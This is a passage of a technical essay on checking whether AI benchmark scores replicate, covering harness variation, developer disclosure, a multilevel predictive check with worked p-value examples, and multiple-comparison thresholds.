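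The result depends on h. If h were only 0.5 points, the ten runs would be worth about 3.6 independent evaluations, though they count as ten for a claim about this one harness. No one can estimate h from the developer's runs alone, since they all use the same harness. An outsider has to estimate it from results in several harnesses.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 71 quantitative results about AI progress and found that 52 came from one measurement programme, run by the evaluation group METR. The results came from 16 sources, but were as concentrated as if 1.85 sources had contributed equally. Costa warns against treating the 52 METR results as independent replications, because they share tasks and methods.

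### What the published pairs cannot show

To find the cause of a gap between a developer's score and an outsider's, someone has to change one thing at a time, as ARC Prize did with the harness. Most pairs of scores come from setups that differ in several ways, and the developer often hasn't described its setup well enough for an outsider to list the differences. A lower outside score may also come from a problem in the outsider's run. When Epoch AI compared companies that host open models, some returned errors or empty answers, and Epoch counted these as failures.

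The pairs are not a random sample either, because outsiders tend to test prominent models and journalists write about large gaps. Where several organisations had reported the same measure for a model, Reuel and colleagues found a difference above their 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. That rate may not hold for scores that nobody has repeated, which are the great majority. Epoch AI's comparison covers only one benchmark and one model per developer, the best one Epoch had tested.

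Agreement between a developer's score and an evaluator's can also be misleading. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score to rule out errors in its own setup, and Epoch AI says that evaluators of open models have to experiment a lot to replicate known scores. This is sensible, but an evaluator who looks for faults only when the scores disagree will get matching scores too often. A predictive check that compares the two scores is then biased towards a pass, so the evaluator should use the first score obtained or report the adjustments.

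### What a developer needs to disclose

An outsider needs the following information to compute a check and interpret the result.

| Information | Use in the check |
|---|---|
| The items used and any left out | Scoring both runs on the same items |
| The number of runs, the score of each, and the rule for choosing the published score | Estimating run noise and correcting for selection |
| The result of every attempt on every item | Separating run noise from item noise |
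| Model version, reasoning effort, temperature, token limit and attempts allowed per item | Testing the same system |
| Prompt, harness version, tools and computing resources | Deciding how much harness variation to tolerate |
| Grading method, including the version of any grading model | Ruling out a change of grader |
| The number of model variants and settings tried | Judging how much selection took place |
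| Who ran each competitor's score, and how | Checking a claimed lead over another model |

A check in the developer's own harness needs at least the information in the first two rows, and developers don't always supply even that. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical document for GPT-6 Astra didn't give the number of items in its internal hallucination test. Without that number, an outsider can't calculate even a binomial standard error.

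Reports often omit basic settings too. Reuel and colleagues looked for details such as the temperature and the prompt template where both a developer and an outsider had reported a score. Outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these details and developers none. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the STREAM reporting standard and found that all three developers needed to describe more fully how they had prompted and equipped the models.

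A developer's reported lead over a competitor could also come from a difference in setup if the developer copied the competitor's score from another report. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open models and found that developers had copied some or all of their competitors' scores in 22 of them. Only eight reports included any evaluation by a third party.

Results for individual items can reveal faults that total scores hide. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a rerun of three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public collection of evaluations. On one benchmark, the official run and the rerun used the same recipe but selected different examples, so their totals were not comparable. On another, the official answers from the Pythia model were blank and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. Someone who saw only the totals would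 have seen a small difference between two low scores for a weak model.

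## A predictive check for benchmark scores, worked through

No published study seems to have applied a replication check of this kind to repeated benchmark runs. The check described here is built from Zhao and Wen's theory and the measurements of benchmark noise, and nobody has tried it on a large set of real repeats.

Machine-learning researchers have measured reproducibility in other ways. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) uses the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the repeated scores divided by their average. For scores of 31.4% and 28%, it is about 8%. Whether that is good depends on the field. According to the paper, typical values are below 10% for enzyme assays and 20–50% for tests on cells and living organisms, and language research will probably establish its own ranges over time. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*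 (2023) calculates how much of the variance in results comes from the test items and how much from other sources. Neither method gives the probability that a sound repeat would differ from the original by as much as the actual one did.

### Existing tools that supply the parts

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) fits Bayesian models with several levels to evaluation results, grouping repeats by item, items by subject area, and so on. Estimates at each level use information from the others, so they stay stable with only ten or twenty results per task. The paper suggests adding levels for harnesses and for runs made at different times, which a check on repeats needs. The UK AI Security Institute distributes the software with ready-made models and plots. The paper lists posterior predictive checks as a way to test whether a model has been fitted properly, but doesn't cover them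 further or use them to judge repeats.

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) replaces pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, with a posterior for the average success rate. Each item's success rate starts with a uniform prior, so an item solved in s of n runs gets an estimate of (s + 1)/(n + 2). Averaging these estimates ranks models in the same order as their plain averages, and the uncertainty of the result has a simple formula.

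A separate uniform prior for each item would give a poor predictive distribution, though. After one run, the estimated chance of success is 2/3 for every solved item and 1/3 for every failed one. If a system solves 31.4% of 500 items, the average estimate is 43.8%, and the method would predict a second score between about 40% and 48%. A repeat that scored exactly 31.4% again would look like a failure to replicate. This happens because the prior treats each item as a separate problem about which nothing is known, so 500 such priors pull the predicted score strongly towards 50%. A multilevel model avoids this by estimating from the data how difficult the items tend to be.

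In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) choose to rerun the item whose next answer should reduce the uncertainty most. On two agent benchmarks, their method needed 43–44% fewer answers than spreading the reruns evenly to estimate how many tasks a system solves reliably. An evaluator could use it to learn the success rates of individual items with fewer reruns. But reruns of selected items don't add up to complete runs, so they can't show whether whole runs shift up or down.

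NIST's *New Report* uses multilevel models to separate differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. The tested AI models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, but their answers to the same question varied more on the formal logic task than on the one about small tables. A repeat run of the logic task should therefore have a wider acceptable range of scores.

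### The model

The model describes one AI system. Let p be the probability that it solves item i in harness h during run r. To keep p between 0 and 1, the model works with the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and adds up several effects:

- result of an attempt: pass with probability p, otherwise fail
- log-odds of p = μ + aᵢ + bₕ + cᵢₕ + dᵣ

μ (mu) is the system's general level, aᵢ is how easy the item is, and bₕ is how much the harness helps overall. The term cᵢₕ allows a harness to suit some items better than others. The last term, dᵣ, is a shift that affects every item in a run, such as when a tool stops working for an afternoon. Each effect comes from a bell curve centred on zero, and the model estimates the curve's width. Even when p is known, the attempt can pass or fail, which is ordinary run noise.

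One run isn't enough to fit this model, because a failed item could be a hard one or bad luck. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about a similar model that also includes graders, and uses three runs for that reason. The simulation then goes as follows:

1. Fit the model to the earlier results. Leave out the repeat under test, which would pull the prediction towards itself.
2. Draw a value for every unknown from the posterior.
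3. Replace the effects of whatever the repeat changes with fresh draws.
4. Calculate p for each item, simulate a pass or fail, and add up the score.
5. Do this several thousand times. Find the share of simulated scores at or above the actual repeat and the share at or below it, and double the smaller one to get the p-value.

Step 3 determines what the check tests.

| What the second team does | What the simulation redraws | What it keeps |
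|---|---|---|
| Regrades the stored answers | Nothing, unless the grader is random | Answers, items, harness |
| Runs the same items in the same harness | Attempts, run shift | Item and harness effects |
| Runs the same items in a new harness | Attempts, run shift, harness effects | Item effects |
| Runs new items in the same harness | Attempts, run shift, item effects | Overall harness effect |
| Runs new items in a new harness | Everything except the general level | μ |

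The first row needs no statistics if the grader follows fixed rules. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) points out that rescoring stored responses gives the same result every time, so any difference must come from a change in the grading. Newly generated responses may score differently even if the grading stays the same. The paper also records the time of each run on commercial models, because a provider can change a model without changing its name.

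Similar choices arise in generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory about how far a score carries over to other acceptable conditions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies the theory to language models that rate learners' writing. It warns that agreement between runs with one prompt and one model supports conclusions only about that prompt and model.

For a single pair of scores, an approximation on the score scale is good enough. Let s be the standard deviation between runs, h the standard deviation between harnesses on the same items, and B/N the variance that comes from the choice of items. With a flat prior on the system's level, the gap between two single-run scores has

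variance = 2 × (s² + h² + B/N)

The factor of 2 is there because the original and the repeat each have their own chance variation, harness and items. The evaluator leaves out h² if both use the same harness, and B/N if both use the same items.

### A repeat that scores 28%

Suppose a system solves 157 of 500 tasks (31.4%) in a first run and 140 (28%) in a repeat, a gap of 3.4 points. The repeat is invented. The 31.4% and the run noise of 1.0 point come from the SWE-bench Verified experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues. Their 31.4% was an average of ten runs, but this example treats it as a single score.

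| Variance model | Standard deviation of the gap | 95% range for the repeat | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial formula, items treated as independent draws | 2.9 | 25.6 to 37.2 | 0.25 |
| Same items and harness, run noise known to be 1.0 | 1.4 | 28.6 to 34.2 | 0.016 |
| Same items and harness, run noise estimated from ten runs | 1.4 | 28.2 to 34.6 | 0.04 |
| Same items in a new harness, h assumed to be 2 | 3.2 | 25.2 to 37.6 | 0.28 |

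The same two scores can easily pass the check or clearly fail it, depending on the variance model. An evaluator who reruns the same tasks in the same harness should use the second or third row, and would flag the repeat. The binomial formula would be correct only if the second team had used 500 new tasks of the same kind.

The third row replaces the bell curve with a t-distribution, whose wider tails allow for a poorly known standard deviation. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of it. The true value could be 1.8 points instead of 1.0, for example, which would make the p-value 0.18. An evaluator who estimates the standard deviation from ten earlier runs and treats that estimate as exact will wrongly flag about 8% of sound repeats instead of 5%. With three earlier runs, the figure is about 19%.

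An outsider may have no noise estimate for the system and have to use one from other systems. The median intraclass correlation for these software agents was about 0.5, which implies run noise of 1.5 points and a p-value of 0.10. Under Wang's rule of thumb, the gap between two models on the same items has roughly the binomial standard error of one score, here 2.1 points, which gives the same answer. So a repeat that is flagged under the system's own noise estimate would pass under a typical one.

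A small pilot with results for each item would help estimate the intraclass correlation. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs on half of their problems predicted the correlation on the other half with an average error of about 0.1. In the example, the correlation is about 0.77. Correlations of 0.67 and 0.87 would give p-values of about 0.04 and 0.001, so an error of that size wouldn't change the conclusion. The correlation may be harder to predict for agents.

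The p-value also depends on how many runs produced the first score. If 31.4% is the average of ten runs, as it was in the real experiment, chance affects it much less. A single repeat of 28% then has a p-value of about 0.01, even with the t-distribution.

The repeat in the last row passes only if the harness allowance, h, is more than about 0.7 points. The assumed 2 points may be too low. The same system averaged 34.4% in the experiment's other harness, which is consistent with an h of about 2, but another model's score dropped from 63.5% to 34.9%. With an h of 3.4, the figure for GLM 5.1 across seven harnesses, the p-value would be 0.50. A pass in a new harness is therefore very weak evidence that the original score was sound.

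### Using the results for each item

If both teams publish their results item by item, the evaluator can check the two runs against each other without an outside estimate of run noise. Suppose that 34 of the 157 tasks solved in the first run fail in the repeat, and 17 tasks that failed in the first run are now solved, which accounts for the drop from 157 to 140. If the runs differ only by noise, a task whose result differs is equally likely to have changed in either direction, so the 51 changes are like 51 coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 34 to 17 has a probability of about 0.02.

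This is close to the 0.016 in the table because run noise of 1.0 point implies that about 50 of the 500 results should change between two runs, and 51 did. The 51 changes give about the same estimate of the noise as the ten earlier runs, but a more precise one.

The published method closest to this check is in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), which develops item-level tests for whether a model has degraded. The paper warns against counting each rerun as a separate item. Ten identical reruns would turn 34 losses and 17 gains into 340 and 170, and the p-value would drop to nearly zero without any new information. The paper instead averages the reruns of each item before testing.

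The coin-toss calculation assumes that chance affects each item independently. If chance can shift many items in a run in the same direction, the p-value comes out too small.

### The spread of 23 runs

Vaghasiya and colleagues' repeated runs of LiveMCPBench can be used to test for such shifts. The 23 runs covered the same 95 tasks and averaged 69.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The test quantity is this standard deviation. The reference model has item effects and ordinary run noise but no run shift, so it simulates sets of 23 runs in which each task succeeds or fails independently. The p-value is the share of simulated sets with a standard deviation of at least 5.4 points.

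The chi-squared distribution gives nearly the same answer without simulation. For 23 runs, the statistic to compare with it is 22 × (5.4/σ)², where σ is the standard deviation under the reference model.

| Assumption about the tasks | Predicted standard deviation | Quantity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally difficult (the binomial ceiling) | 4.7 | 29 | 0.15 |
| Intraclass correlation of 0.5 | 3.3 | 57 | Less than 0.0001 |

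Chance can explain the spread only if the tasks hardly differ in difficulty, because the check would flag the runs at any intraclass correlation above about 0.15. A value that low seems unlikely for ordinary tasks, since Zhou and colleagues' lowest was 0.59 and the median for the software agents was 0.5.

If the true correlation is 0.5, the shared shifts have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, which is larger than that of the independent noise. The random grader isn't an obvious cause, because it adds noise to each task separately, which can't raise the spread above the binomial ceiling. Results for individual tasks could show which ones failed together.

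Ignoring shared shifts makes a check on later repeats too strict. An evaluator who assumed independent tasks and a correlation of 0.5 would accept a gap of up to 9.3 points between two LiveMCPBench runs. If the real standard deviation of run scores is 5.4 points, about 22% of pairs of sound runs differ by more than that. Setting the range from the observed spread of complete runs avoids this problem, but the check then accepts gaps of up to about 15 points.

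Neither worked case needs special Bayesian software, because any statistics package includes the t and chi-squared distributions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a deliberately non-Bayesian toolkit, though it concedes that one of its recommendations favours Bayesian methods. It argues that reporting no uncertainty is a much greater danger than picking the wrong school of statistics, which is clearly right for a single pair of scores. The multilevel model becomes useful when harnesses, items and runs all vary and there is little data on each.

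### How many harnesses are enough

The harness allowance had the largest effect on the first case and is the hardest quantity to estimate. More tasks or runs don't improve the estimate, because each harness provides only one observation of how harnesses differ. The table assumes that harness effects follow a bell curve and the estimate of h is 2 points. The last column gives the largest gap that would pass at each end of the interval, with run noise of 1.0.

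| Harnesses tested | 95% interval for h, as a multiple of the estimate | Interval if the estimate is 2 points | Largest gap that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 1.0 to 12.6 | 4 to 35 points |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 | 1.2 to 5.7 | 4 to 16 points |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 1.4 to 3.7 | 5 to 11 points |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 2.9 | 5 to 9 points |

With five harnesses, an evaluator can't tell whether a gap of 10 points is normal. Ten harnesses are a reasonable minimum for a check people will rely on, and even then the upper limit for the standard deviation is more than twice the lower one. GLM 5.1's standard deviation of 3.4 points was estimated from seven harnesses, and their scores are compatible with a true value anywhere from 2.2 to 7.5 points.

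The problem is probably worse with real harnesses. Some share code, so ten of them may provide less information than ten independent ones. Their effects also don't follow a bell curve, because a serious fault in a harness can halve a score, but no harness doubles it.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) shows how imprecise an estimate from a small design can be. It tested models in four scaffolds (another word for harnesses) on four benchmarks, and used five of the models to estimate how well differences between models carry over to other scaffolds and benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval came from resampling the five models, and resampling the four scaffolds as well would probably have widened it further.

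A Bayesian analyst can add a prior for h, but with so few harnesses the result may depend mostly on that prior. In one of their examples, Luettgau and colleagues give the standard deviation between subject areas a prior that keeps it mostly below 0.2 in log-odds. They didn't intend this prior for harnesses, and it would be a bad choice there. In the 500-task example, a harness standard deviation of 2 points corresponds to about 0.4 in log-odds, and the prior gives a value that large a probability below 1 in 10,000. If harnesses really varied that much and there was too little data to outweigh the prior, the check would flag about a third of sound repeats in a new harness instead of 5%. An evaluator should report the p-value for several values of h, or state the value at which the check's result changes, which was 0.7 points in the 500-task example.

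### Choosing the test quantity

The total score is the obvious test quantity for a claim about a score, but it misses changes that cancel out. Suppose a new version of a grader fails 45 tasks that used to pass and passes 45 that used to fail, so the score stays the same. If earlier runs show that about 50 results normally change, with a standard deviation of at most 6.7, then 90 changes is about six standard deviations above the usual number. The number of changed results is therefore a good second test quantity whenever item-level results exist.

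The evaluator can check other quantities to test for specific problems. If the developer may have published its best run, the one-sided check is better. If the infrastructure may be faulty, the evaluator can count the attempts that ended without an answer. For a set of runs, the standard deviation detects shared shifts, as in the LiveMCPBench case, but the average would not. The evaluator should choose the quantities before looking at the repeat.

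The same applies to choosing pairs. Bjarnason and colleagues' ten runs of the system in the first case included scores of 32.4% and 28.8%. This 3.6-point gap is larger than the one the check flagged, though nothing had changed between the runs. Ten runs form 45 pairs, and the highest and lowest scores will often look inconsistent if somebody picks them out afterwards.

### Many checks at once

Suppose a developer reports twenty benchmark scores and an outsider repeats all of them. If every score is sound, a check at the 0.05 level will still flag one on average, and the chance of at least one flag is 64%. Zhao and Wen would keep the threshold and look at all the p-values together. Four or more flags would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

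That figure assumes the benchmarks are independent. If the outsider ran all twenty in one harness with too little memory, that single problem could lower many scores together and cause many of the flags. An evaluator who sees several flags should check for a shared cause before concluding that the developer's scores are unreliable.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The next table shows how often three checks flag a real change in the first case, where run noise is 1.0 point and the items and harness stay the same.

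| True change in the score | Same-items check, one run each | Same-items check, five runs each | Binomial check, one run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 point | 11% | 35% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 points | 29% | 89% | 0.4% |
| 4 points | 81% | Over 99% | 11% |

The binomial check produces almost no false alarms here, but it misses nearly nine out of ten drops of 4 points. An evaluator who used it would conclude that benchmark scores reproduce very well.

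Rules based on overlapping intervals have a similar bias. Hariri and colleagues recommend declaring a difference only when two intervals don't overlap. For two equally noisy scores with 95% intervals, this rule flags sound pairs about 0.6% of the time instead of 5%, and it would pass the repeat of 28%. That caution makes sense for a leaderboard, where the usual mistake is announcing a winner too early, but it hides failures to reproduce. Luettgau and colleagues go further and treat two models as equivalent when one interval lies entirely inside the other. This would be a mistake for replication, because a noisy enough repeat has an interval wide enough to contain that of almost any original.

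Suppose an evaluator checks 100 repeats, ten of which have a real drop of 4 points. With one run each and a threshold of 0.05, the same-items check would catch about eight of the ten and raise four or five false alarms. At 0.01, it would catch six and raise about one false alarm. The expense of benchmark runs is usually small compared with the stakes of the decisions that depend on them, so it seems better to use the 0.05 threshold and do more runs for every flagged pair.

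Both the developer and the outsider have to do those extra runs. If the developer's first score was lucky, an outsider who repeats the benchmark fifty times will only confirm that the average is lower than that score. The developer has to rerun its own setup to show whether the original score was luck or the two setups differ.
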